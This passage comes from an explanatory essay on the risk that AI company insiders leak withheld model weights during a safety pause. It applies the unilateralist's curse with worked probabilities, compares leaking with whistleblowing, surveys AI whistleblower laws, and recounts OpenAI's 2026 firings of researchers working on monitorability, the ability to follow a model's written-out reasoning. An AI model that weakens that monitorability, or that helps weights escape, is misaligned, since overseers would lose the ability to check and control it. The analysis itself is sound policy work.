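None of these four people is known to have been protesting a pause, and Ding had left Google long before OpenAI announced its first pause. The cases show that AI engineers are sometimes accused of taking secrets, often in connection with a new employer or business. They can't show what people do when their company withholds a model they think it should release.

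The records also contain only people who were caught or accused. Herbig could not count undiscovered spies, and CERT could not study thefts that employers never noticed or kept quiet about. These samples probably include more careless thieves than careful ones.

This bias affects theft more than leaks, because a theft can stay hidden. Thefts are therefore likely to be undercounted more than leaks are, which supports the view that insiders with something to gain take secrets quietly.

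Trade-secret law also skews the record of motives. To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, American prosecutors must show that the person intended the secrets to be used for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner. An engineer who steals them for a start-up easily fits that description. Someone who posts weights publicly out of anger or principle fits it less well, though a prosecutor could argue that anyone who downloaded the model would benefit. Court records of trade-secret theft will therefore contain many people who wanted money or a better job, however common other motives are.

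## Why one dissenter is enough: the unilateralist's curse

A company could convince almost all its staff that a pause is right and still lose the weights, because a leak takes only one person. When any one of several people can act alone, the person most in favor of acting decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In one of their examples, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon many people know the details.

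In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each person wants to act only if the act would do the world more good than harm, and people disagree only because their estimates contain different errors. The curse therefore doesn't depend on money or resentment, though these might also motivate an insider.

The name is a play on the *winner's curse* in auctions. If several companies separately estimate what an oil field is worth, the average estimate may be about right, but the company that overestimated most will win and probably pay too much. Similarly, the person who most overestimates the benefits of a leak is the most likely to carry it out.

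### How often somebody gets it wrong

Let V be the true value to the world of releasing a model's weights, meaning the good it would do minus the harm. Nobody knows V, and each person's estimate of it is V plus a random error that is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds lie between −1 and +1.

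Now suppose that V is −1, so the release would do harm. A person will mistake it for a good idea if their error is greater than +1, which happens 15.9% of the time. Call this probability q. If N people make their estimates independently, the probability that at least one of them makes this mistake is

1 − (1 − q)^N

The probability is 57.8% for five people and 96.8% for twenty. The table also gives the probability for releases that would do two or three times as much harm.

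| People able to release the model | V = −1 | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | 2.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | 12.6% |

People are less likely to mistake a release for a good one when it is very harmful, but among a hundred people even a rare mistake becomes fairly likely. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* illustrates this with a thought experiment in which ten organisations each judge a difficult question correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one is wrong.

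The same people would do much better if they voted. With five voters and V = −1, a majority would wrongly approve the release only 3.1% of the time. The vote depends on the middle estimate, which is usually close to the truth, whereas unilateral action depends on the highest.

### Thinking a leak good and doing it

These figures count people who think a release would do good, and most people who think so would never leak anything. They may feel bound by a promise, fear prison or simply not want the responsibility. If p is the probability that a particular person actually leaks the weights during a pause, the probability that somebody does is

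1 − (1 − p)^N

If 15.9% of the people with access wrongly think a leak would do good, and one in a hundred of those would go through with it, then p, the chance that any one person leaks the weights, is 0.159 × 0.01, or about 0.0016. The chance of a leak is then 3.1% with twenty people, 14.7% with a hundred, and 79.6% with a thousand. When this chance is small, it is roughly N × p, where N is the number of people with access, so halving either number about halves the risk. A developer can reduce N by limiting who can reach the weights, and the way it treats staff may change p.

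A long pause is riskier than a short one because people have more time to leak the weights. If each of a hundred people has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of leaking them in a month, the risk of a leak is about 1% over one month and 21% over two years. This assumes that each person's monthly chance stays constant, but a real dissenter might become more willing to act over time.

People also differ in how likely they are to leak, and one determined person can add more risk than everyone else combined. If a hundred people each have a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is 9.5%. If one of them instead has a 20% chance, it rises to 27.5%. An average for the whole staff would not show that most of this risk comes from one person.

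These values of p are invented, because nobody has measured how likely an AI company's employees are to leak weights. The formula shows how the risk grows with the number of people and the length of the pause, but it can't forecast how likely a leak is.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people who can act alone for the common good should become less likely to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this.

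#### Deliberating together

People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If five people relied on the average of their estimates, they would misjudge the release in the example only 1.3% of the time.

An employee who thinks a pause is mistaken can check that view without mentioning leaks. They can ask why the company withheld the model, read the test results and discuss their objections with colleagues who disagree. They might learn of a danger they hadn't seen in their own work, or their questions might reveal that another team had misread a test.

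But deliberation may not settle the matter. Bostrom and colleagues note that people often still disagree after they have all seen the evidence, and that they may not know who else is able to act. An employee may not know which contractors or cloud engineers can access the weights. Someone considering a leak also has a strong reason to keep quiet, since a colleague might report them. A conversation that could change their mind is therefore most likely to happen early, when they think the pause is wrong but aren't yet considering a leak.

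#### Correcting one's own estimate

A person can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Experienced bidders at an auction bid less than they think the item is worth, because they know they will win mainly when they have overestimated it. An employee considering a leak can similarly ask how good it would be if their estimate of its value were the highest among everyone able to leak the weights.

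Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much allowance to make in a simple case where the act is as likely to be good as bad before anyone looks at the evidence, and the errors in people's estimates are about as large as the real differences in value. If only one person can act, they should do so if their estimate of the act's value is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

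An employee who values a leak at +0.8 should go ahead if no one else could leak the weights, but not if three colleagues could too, because the threshold for acting should then be higher. If all four used the higher threshold and the true value was −1, the chance that any of them would act would fall from about 50% to 9%. If the true value was +1, at least one of them would still act about 94% of the time.

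For a model withheld as dangerous, the starting assumption is probably too favorable to release. If most releases of such models would do harm, the threshold for releasing one should be even higher.

The correction is harder to make when the others may be making it too. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post that applies game theory to the HIV example, considers a scientist who thinks publication would do good. Her choice matters only if nobody else publishes. If the others are acting on their own impressions, their silence means that they all think publication would do harm, so she should stay silent too. But the others can reason in the same way, so they might be silent whatever they think. In that case she learns nothing from their silence and should trust her own judgement again.

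Scientists can escape this circle if each one who favours publication publishes only some of the time. In one of the post's examples, fifteen people each have a 75% chance of judging correctly. If they all followed their own impressions, at least one would publish a harmful paper 98.7% of the time. If they were perfectly rational, each person in favour would publish with a probability of about 15%, and the harmful paper would still be published about 43% of the time. A majority vote would approve it only 1.7% of the time.

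The fact that nobody has leaked the model is only weak evidence that an employee's colleagues support the pause. They may think it is foolish but respect their contracts and fear prosecution. What they say about the pause is better evidence of their judgement.

#### Deferring to the group

People who can't agree, and don't trust themselves to make the correction, can still let somebody else decide. Bostrom and colleagues sum this up as "comply in action, defy in thought". An employee who follows this rule may still believe the pause is wrong, and say so, but does not act alone on that belief.

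"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" describes a rule that lets only the tallest person able to act decide. The tallest person's judgement is no better than anyone else's, but the rule gives the group one chance to make the mistake instead of many. In the example with V = −1, at least one of five people acting alone wrongly chooses release 57.8% of the time, compared with 15.9% for the tallest person. An employee can therefore see a benefit in leaving the decision to the chief executive without thinking that the chief executive is wiser than the staff.

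The rule does worse than letting people act alone when the release would do good. With V = +1, the tallest person would wrongly hold the model back 15.9% of the time, while at least one of five people acting alone would almost certainly release it. Unlike a leak, though, a mistaken pause is reversible, because the company can release the model later.

More realistically, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws and customs if the curse would be lifted when everyone did so. An employee's contract, trade-secret law and the company's procedure for approving releases all leave the decision to someone other than the person with access. Law is less helpful between countries. If each government lets its own companies decide, the most permissive government can make a release possible on its own, just as the most optimistic employee can.

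People can also create a procedure where none exists. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines. Many people could have broken this pause, but it lasted less than a year and had a clear purpose, so it may have been easier to respect than a pause announced by management with no end date.

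If the company will not hold a vote, an employee can imagine one and leak only if a majority of those able to leak would vote for it. This works badly if people assume that others agree with them, but it should still restrain those who know they are in the minority. *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter from laboratory staff, gave employees at frontier laboratories some evidence of their colleagues' views, and it is hard to imagine a majority voting to break a safety pause in light of it. But signing a general letter is different from supporting a particular pause, and people who disagreed had no reason to sign.

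It is also unclear who should have a vote. Bostrom and colleagues note that polling only the people able to act may skew the result, because some people who thought the project was a bad idea will have chosen not to acquire the ability. At an AI company, researchers with doubts about a model may have refused to work on it. A leak would also affect millions of people who have no access to the weights, and their views arguably count too.

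### What experiments have found

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, and three supplementary studies with another 847, that tested whether people fall prey to the curse. Some participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges, responded to imagined situations. Members of the public played games for money. The people who could bring about an event shared a goal but had different information about whether the event would serve it.

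Participants usually acted too often. Many went ahead if their own information made the event look slightly better than the alternative, although others might have known more. But participants also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from acts that looked worthwhile. This reluctance reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high.

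*Unilateralist*, a simulation that Baldava built using the experimenters' data, describes one of the games. A group had to choose between two boxes, one of which held a reward. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B, in which case everybody got whatever was in B. Each player received a private clue that was 51% to 100% reliable, and decided beforehand how reliable a clue had to be for them to act on it.

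Baldava's simulation also gives a rough idea of what players did. In groups of three playing for a cent, the average player needed a clue that was about 76% reliable, close to the ideal of 75%. As groups grew, the ideal rose steeply but the players' standard hardly changed. For groups of forty, he puts the ideal at about 96% and the players' standard at 77%. With a dollar at stake instead of a cent, players wanted clues about four percentage points more reliable. These are approximations he made for a teaching model, and the figures for large groups depend on how accurate his fitted curves are.

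The results suggest that people notice when a decision matters but don't adequately adjust for how many others could make it. An AI company where a hundred people can access a model's weights may therefore face a greater risk of a leak than one where three can, even if their employees are equally careful. But the games lacked most of what restrains a real employee, including the risk of breaking the law or losing a career.

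Other evidence on whether people correct their own estimates is mixed. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites a study of American federal auctions in which firms bid quite rationally, but people did not in an experiment by Holt and Sherman (1994), which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines. Buyers bid for a company that was worth 50% more to them than to the seller, but only the seller knew its value. The seller would therefore accept a low bid only if the company was worth little. In one version, the best bid was 3.00 and a buyer who ignored this connection would bid 3.56, but the average bid was even higher. Firms in real auctions can hire experts and learn from earlier bids, while someone deciding whether to leak a model probably has no expert to consult and has never faced the decision before.

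Research on responsibility helps explain why someone might think an act is good but not do it. The University of Zurich's *Deciding for others*, which describes a 2026 study in *Science Advances* by Sherry Dongqi Bao and colleagues, reports that people become less confident when they decide for others, even if they are just as competent. That loss of confidence could hold back a potential leaker, who would be deciding for nearly everyone, but it might not restrain someone who feels that the company is the one deciding for everyone by withholding the model.

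### How well the model fits an AI company

The calculations above assume that people err independently. But staff at one company read the same internal reports and talk to the same colleagues, so they will often be wrong together. Suppose half of the variation in people's errors comes from something they all share, such as a misleading test result, and the other half is independent. With V = −1, the chance that at least one of twenty people misjudges the release falls from 96.8% to about 65%. If they shared every error, it would be 15.9%, the same as for one person.

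Shared errors also weaken the remedies, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters have made. In the example with five people, the chance that a majority wrongly approves the release rises from 3.1% to about 11%. A company whose staff all think alike would have fewer lone dissenters but might be more likely to make a bad decision together. Contractors, customers and outside testers see different evidence and have different colleagues, so their errors are probably more independent.

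Real motives are mixed too. An engineer with a shelved project may honestly believe that the world needs the model, partly because they want the project to succeed. Such wishful thinking raises estimates of a release's value, which makes a mistaken leak more likely than the unilateralist's curse model implies. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N still applies to people who act out of spite, since it doesn't depend on motive. But the remedies don't help with them, because someone who wants to damage the company has no interest in correcting an estimate of the common good.

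Secrecy makes it harder to deliberate. During a pause, a company may restrict test results to a few teams, and staff can't consult outside experts without breaching confidence. Staff also rely more on private impressions, which makes their errors more independent. A developer may therefore reduce the curse by explaining the evidence to everyone with access to the weights. But if the evidence describes how to misuse the model, sharing it widely is also dangerous.

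#### When the leaders are the biased ones

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one of several people can block a project. The most pessimistic of them then decides, and too many good projects are blocked. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. If any one of five executives could stop a model's release, the company would withhold some models that most of the executives would have released. An employee might reasonably suspect that a pause came about this way, and it would be worth asking who made the decision.

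Leaders may also have motives that they don't admit, such as protecting sales. Deferring to them replaces many independent errors with one systematic bias, and Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that deference can mean submitting to a biased procedure. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) also warned that conformity could help groups that are already powerful. They imagined a mafia cartel that any one boss could destroy by withdrawing. Society would be better off if the bosses did not defer to one another.

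Somebody who thinks that a few companies are hoarding a powerful technology could find the comparison with a criminal cartel persuasive, even though an AI company is not one. But the argument depends on the employee's judgement of the leaders, and employees can be wrong about that too. If twenty people each have to decide whether their employer is corrupt, the one with the lowest opinion of management is the most likely to act. Suspicion of the leaders is therefore a reason to bring in an independent check, but it doesn't make anyone's private judgement more reliable.

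### Is the curse really a problem?

#### Institutions that catch mistakes

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, wrote that the argument "has the advantage of being true" but asked how much it matters in practice, since societies already have ways of managing overconfident individuals. He gave the example of a researcher whose computer search finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. Many others are running similar searches, so the researcher's estimate could be too optimistic. But the researcher should almost certainly pass the drug on, because later testing exists to find such problems. Markets similarly depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas most people consider worthless, and if most people are right, usually only the entrepreneurs and their investors lose.

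Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for activities with a small chance of disaster, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. He named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as an example of all three. A leak of weights fits his argument well because it bypasses the later stages that would protect the public from a mistake. Other people can still reject a drug after the researcher passes it on, but nobody can block weights that have already leaked.

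His examples also suggest that leaking an AI model would matter less if the company had withheld it for purely commercial reasons and its abilities were already widely available. Other protections would then probably limit the harm from one employee's error of judgement.

#### The dissenters who were right

A more hostile reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, argues that people already face too much pressure to conform, and that a principle of conformity would add to it. People want to stay loyal to their friends, and institutions punish dissent with anything from lost promotions to prison. The post lists people who did great good by acting against authority or prevailing opinion, including Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman and Ignaz Semmelweis.

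Bostrom and colleagues concede much of the historical point, writing that "it is not at all clear" that following their principle in the past would have done more good than harm. Their main example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most colleagues with access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have gone against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might have gone differently if it had included the public. In the 2013 version, they also discussed Galileo. Their principle seemed to imply that he should have obeyed the Church, which they admitted was "embarrassing for our argumentation".

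"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives two possible explanations for why unilateral action might have turned out well in the past. It may have been luck, in which case people should still follow the principle. Or the curse may have offset excessive deference to authority. If that deference persists, removing the curse could make matters worse, because nothing would offset the deference.

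AI employees face strong pressures against leaking, from criminal law to the loss of their shares, and these may already counteract the curse. But that doesn't mean more of them should leak. Whether the pressure is too strong depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and most of the successful dissenters in the post could have done much less. Semmelweis wanted doctors to wash their hands, and a hospital could have dropped the practice if he had been wrong. Schindler and Tubman rescued people from regimes that had no interest in those people's welfare, so they weren't disagreeing with colleagues who shared their goals.

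History also includes people who turned out to be wrong. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia. He reportedly said they "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, and it took only one who thought it harmless. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, realised in 1939 that uranium might make a bomb possible and at first resolved to tell nobody. After the war began, he feared that Germany was already building one and told colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project because he had come to believe he had overestimated the German threat.

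Rotblat's decision is closer to that of an insider who believes that rivals will succeed anyway. He had the common good in mind and a sensible reason to fear a competitor, but he misjudged how close that competitor was to succeeding. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision was a mistake overall.

A similar dispute arose in biology after one team made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in a laboratory. The worry was that publishing the work might help someone make a weapon. Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether the curse explained why the team had made the virus. If a hundred scientists could do such work, and each had a 1% chance of going ahead independently of the others, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%.

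*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* makes an exception for weapons technology, on the grounds that people already understand the dangers there and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The exception would cover many models that developers withhold because of their hacking or biological abilities. But the claim about altruists is less convincing for AI, because some people sincerely believe that everyone should have the most powerful models. One commenter on the post proposed that people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". An employee who followed that advice would keep arguing against the pause but would not leak the weights.

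## Whistleblowing and leaking weights compared

Whistleblowing has a fairly settled meaning, and most of the usual arguments for it do not extend to leaking model weights. An insider who published a withheld model might well call it whistleblowing, and would benefit from the label because people tend to admire whistleblowers and many countries protect them by law.

### What whistleblowing is

Most researchers use the definition of whistleblowing that Janet Near and Marcia Miceli gave in *Organizational Dissidence* (1985). They define whistleblowers as current or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral, or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to someone who may be able to do something about them. That person can belong to the same organisation, so an engineer who tells the board about falsified safety tests is a whistleblower.

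Near and Miceli described what whistleblowers do without saying when it is right. Richard De George, who wrote a standard textbook on business ethics, argued that employees may go public if their company is going to do serious harm to the public, they have told their immediate superior, and they have then tried every other route inside the company, up to the board. In his view, they have a duty to go public if they also have documents that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think that publicity will prevent the harm.

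In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996), Michael Davis objected that whistleblowers seldom prevent harm. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, gave his evidence only after it exploded. Davis instead based the duty to blow the whistle on complicity, arguing that people should reveal what they know when they have good grounds to believe that their organisation is doing serious wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent.

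In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), Candice Delmas compared the unauthorised disclosure of state secrets to vigilantism, because one person overrides a decision that belongs to public institutions. She thought it could still be justified if it exposed serious wrongdoing, or policies that citizens needed to know about to debate them, and if the whistleblower took care to limit the harm.

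### Five tests for a leak

These accounts differ, but together they suggest five questions about a disclosure. Did it expose a wrong? Had the person tried internal channels? Did they disclose only what was needed? Could the audience act on it? Was the person willing to be held accountable for it?

Daniel Ellsberg does well on all five. The Pentagon Papers showed that the US government had misled the public about the Vietnam War. He took them to senators before going to newspapers, and he withheld the volumes on peace negotiations. Voters and Congress could press for an end to the war. He also gave himself up to face charges that carried more than a hundred years in prison. A judge dismissed them in 1973 because of government misconduct.

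Somebody who leaks a model to end a pause usually has no comparable wrong to expose. De George had in mind companies that sell dangerous products, not companies that withhold them. Withholding a model could lead to deaths if the model would have sped up medical research, but few people call it wrongdoing when a drug company delays a medicine for another trial. A company could still behave badly during a pause. It might lie about its reasons, or announce a halt and secretly keep using the model to build a successor. An insider who revealed either would be a whistleblower, but they could do so without leaking the weights.

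The condition about internal channels is easier to meet. An insider could argue with managers for months and then write to the board. But an employee who got a proper hearing has already had what those channels offer, and losing the argument does not give them a right to act alone.

Leaking weights compares worst with whistleblowing on limiting the disclosure. Daniel Ellsberg could leave out a few volumes of the Pentagon Papers and still make his point. But a model's skills at translating poems and at finding flaws in software are stored in the same weights, so nobody can publish one without the other.

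In one sense a leak is more effective than any report, because it ends the pause for that model at once. But a whistleblower gives facts to people who then decide what to do, such as a board, a regulator or the voters, while a leaker makes the decision for them and also gives the model to anyone who wants to misuse it.

A leaker could show sincerity by signing their name, but whoever posted LLaMA and Miqu did not. Anonymity doesn't disqualify a whistleblower, since a good investigator can check an anonymous report, and Delmas has argued that people who break the law on principle need not always accept punishment. But answering for a leak afterwards does little good, because a confession will not bring the weights back if the leaker has misjudged the model.

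### Information and capability

A whistleblower's report gives people information about a model. It might reveal that the model helped a tester plan a cyberattack, or that the company skipped a test. Reading the report doesn't enable anyone to carry out the attack. Leaked weights give people the capability, and anyone who downloads them can use it for any purpose.

Investigators can also correct a mistaken report, whereas a developer can't recall leaked weights. In December 2025 Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* criticised the Chinese company DeepSeek for releasing a strong open-weight model with no published evidence of safety testing. It cited the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 as a cautionary example. After that model's release, people discovered that it could generate child sexual abuse material. The official copy eventually came down, but other copies still circulate widely.

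Weights are also poor evidence of wrongdoing. They are numbers that no journalist can read, and running the model shows what it can do but not why the company withheld it. Proof that a safety claim was a pretext would be in emails, meeting minutes and test reports.

METR and the UK's AI Security Institute already test models whose weights are private, which weakens the argument an insider might make that independent researchers need the weights to determine whether the model is dangerous.

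Information and capability are not perfectly distinct. A test report that listed the steps a model used to make a virus more infectious could help a criminal almost as much as the model itself. A careful whistleblower would leave out those steps and could still report the dangerous result.

People who have campaigned for AI whistleblowers accept limits of this kind. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They objected to confidentiality agreements that prevented them from warning the public about risks, but said that people raising concerns should protect trade secrets and avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

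### What the law protects

No current or proposed law in the table below would protect someone who published a withheld model's weights. Each protects people who report particular problems, mostly to particular recipients.

| Law | Status, early December 2026 | Who can use it | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious AI incidents | Catastrophic dangers; breaches of the Act | State attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority in the company |
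| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, breaches of federal law, neglected dangers | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people with authority in the company |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | In force | People who learn of a breach through their work | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The company, authorities and sometimes the public |
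| US trade-secret immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | In force | Any individual | Trade secrets that help to report a suspected crime or other breach of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal |

#### California

California's SB 53, which the Legislature passed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing covered employees for certain reports or blocking those reports by contract. To be protected, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe, even if mistakenly, that the company has broken the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public.

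The danger must also come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Lost share value doesn't count as damage, so employees can't use the Act to complain that a pause is costing them money. An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for risk may not be covered, though California's general whistleblower law still lets such employees report breaches.

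SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. Reports to the attorney general are exempt from public-records requests. The attorney general may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. From 2027, the attorney general must also publish an anonymised summary each year. A whistleblower who wants a public debate may therefore wait a long time for one.

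The Act counts the unauthorised removal of weights as a "critical safety incident" if it results in death, injury or damage to property. If criminals used a leaked model to do such harm, the developer would have to report the incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger.

Companies that retaliate rarely admit it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. SB 53 makes such disputes easier for employees to win. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.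 But the executive's concerns were about child safety, which would probably fall below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. Luskin (2025) thought the whistleblower provisions missed the mark but welcomed this channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights.

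#### Congress

American federal law protects government employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, but it has no equivalent protection for people at private AI companies. Most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, though New York is an exception. Sayidali and colleagues take the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected that person, because the danger might not have been illegal.

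U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 to close this gap. The bill would protect workers who reported a company's failure to respond properly to a serious danger, even if that failure was legal, or a security lapse that might let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means". Workers whom the company punished for reporting could get their jobs back with double back pay, and no contract could take that right away.

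The bill protects workers only for a "lawful act", and posting a company's trade secrets online is not normally lawful. It also does not include the public among the permitted recipients. Someone who leaked weights would be exploiting the sort of lapse that the bill encourages people to report.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Democrats won both houses in the midterm elections on 3 November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in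 early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

#### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive gives people who go public the most protection of these laws. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It protects a person who goes to the press if the authorities have failed to act in time, usually within three months, or if the person reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

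Whistleblowers under the EU Whistleblower Directive are not liable for breaking confidentiality if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Almost no leak of weights would meet that condition. If a company had hidden a failed safety test, publishing the results would reveal it, and publishing the model as well would only add danger. The directive would also be of little practical use to an engineer fired in San Francisco.

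#### Trade secrets

An immunity in American trade-secret law, whose text appears in the Government Publishing Office's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, comes closest to giving people permission to hand over secret material. A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, but "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". They may also put the secret in a court filing under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1833*, the immunity also covers contractors and consultants, but doesn't excuse illegal acts such as breaking into a computer system to get the material.

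In principle, this immunity could cover someone who gave weights to an official, in confidence, as evidence of a crime. This would be strange, because the official could instead demand to test the model on the company's own machines and avoid having to protect a dangerous file. The immunity could not cover publication, since posting a file online is not a confidential disclosure. An insider who merely disagreed with a pause would also have no legal violation to report.

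### Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner belonged to a team looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted that it was unclear at the time what they had supposedly leaked.

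Aschenbrenner gave his version two months later, and the blogger thezvi discussed it at length in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep foreign governments from stealing its secrets, and that he had angered managers by sharing it with board members. The alleged leak was a document of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing, he said, anything sensitive. OpenAI denied firing him for raising security concerns.

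If his account is right, the memo was whistleblowing of the kind De George recommended, because he reported a serious danger to the board rather than the press. The federal bill would probably have protected it as a report of a security lapse, but Congress had no such bill in 2024. He sent the other document outside the company to ask for advice rather than to expose a wrong, so the dispute over it is about whether its contents were confidential.

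His case is sometimes grouped with leaks because OpenAI used the word "leak". But he was arguing for tighter protection of the company's models, which is the opposite of what someone who leaks weights wants.

### The October 2026 firings

OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety researchers in autumn 2026 raised similar questions. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes. All three wanted to preserve *monitorability*, people's ability to follow a model's reasoning because the model writes it out step by step.

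On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source. According to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

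OpenAI's research leaders defended firing the three safety researchers in a 9 October note, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and breached trust in ways that went beyond anything the researchers had mentioned in public. They also said OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to the researchers' contact with METR, the outside group investigating the break-in. It has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

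The researchers deny having shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, sets out what each says about the reason:

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He says a manager told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that OpenAI had fired him over the way he communicated with the group. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
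- Wang says the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says she had asked it to remove that access. She told the Journal that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI told the newspaper that the access itself was not the problem.
- Balesni says OpenAI implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He had shared a proposal on monitorability with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and took out company secrets first.

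Korbak said in a statement that he believes he lost his job for warning about monitorability (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni made a similar accusation (Scripps News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Greenblatt denies having given confidential information to The Information.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but Korbak calls them basic security practice in Silicon Valley. OpenAI may have legal reasons for keeping its evidence private, but without it outsiders can't check the accusation. The blogger thezvi observed that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record, while accepting that the company might have had a good reason.

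On the researchers' account, their contact with Greenblatt was authorised work, not whistleblowing. If OpenAI is right that they passed on secrets, SB 53 would probably not protect them, because independent researchers are not among its permitted recipients. The federal bill has the same gap. Korbak says he also raised concerns internally that METR would get too little access, and Balesni took his proposal to a board member and a senior executive. SB 53 could protect these internal complaints if they concerned a catastrophic risk and the employee's job covered that kind of risk.

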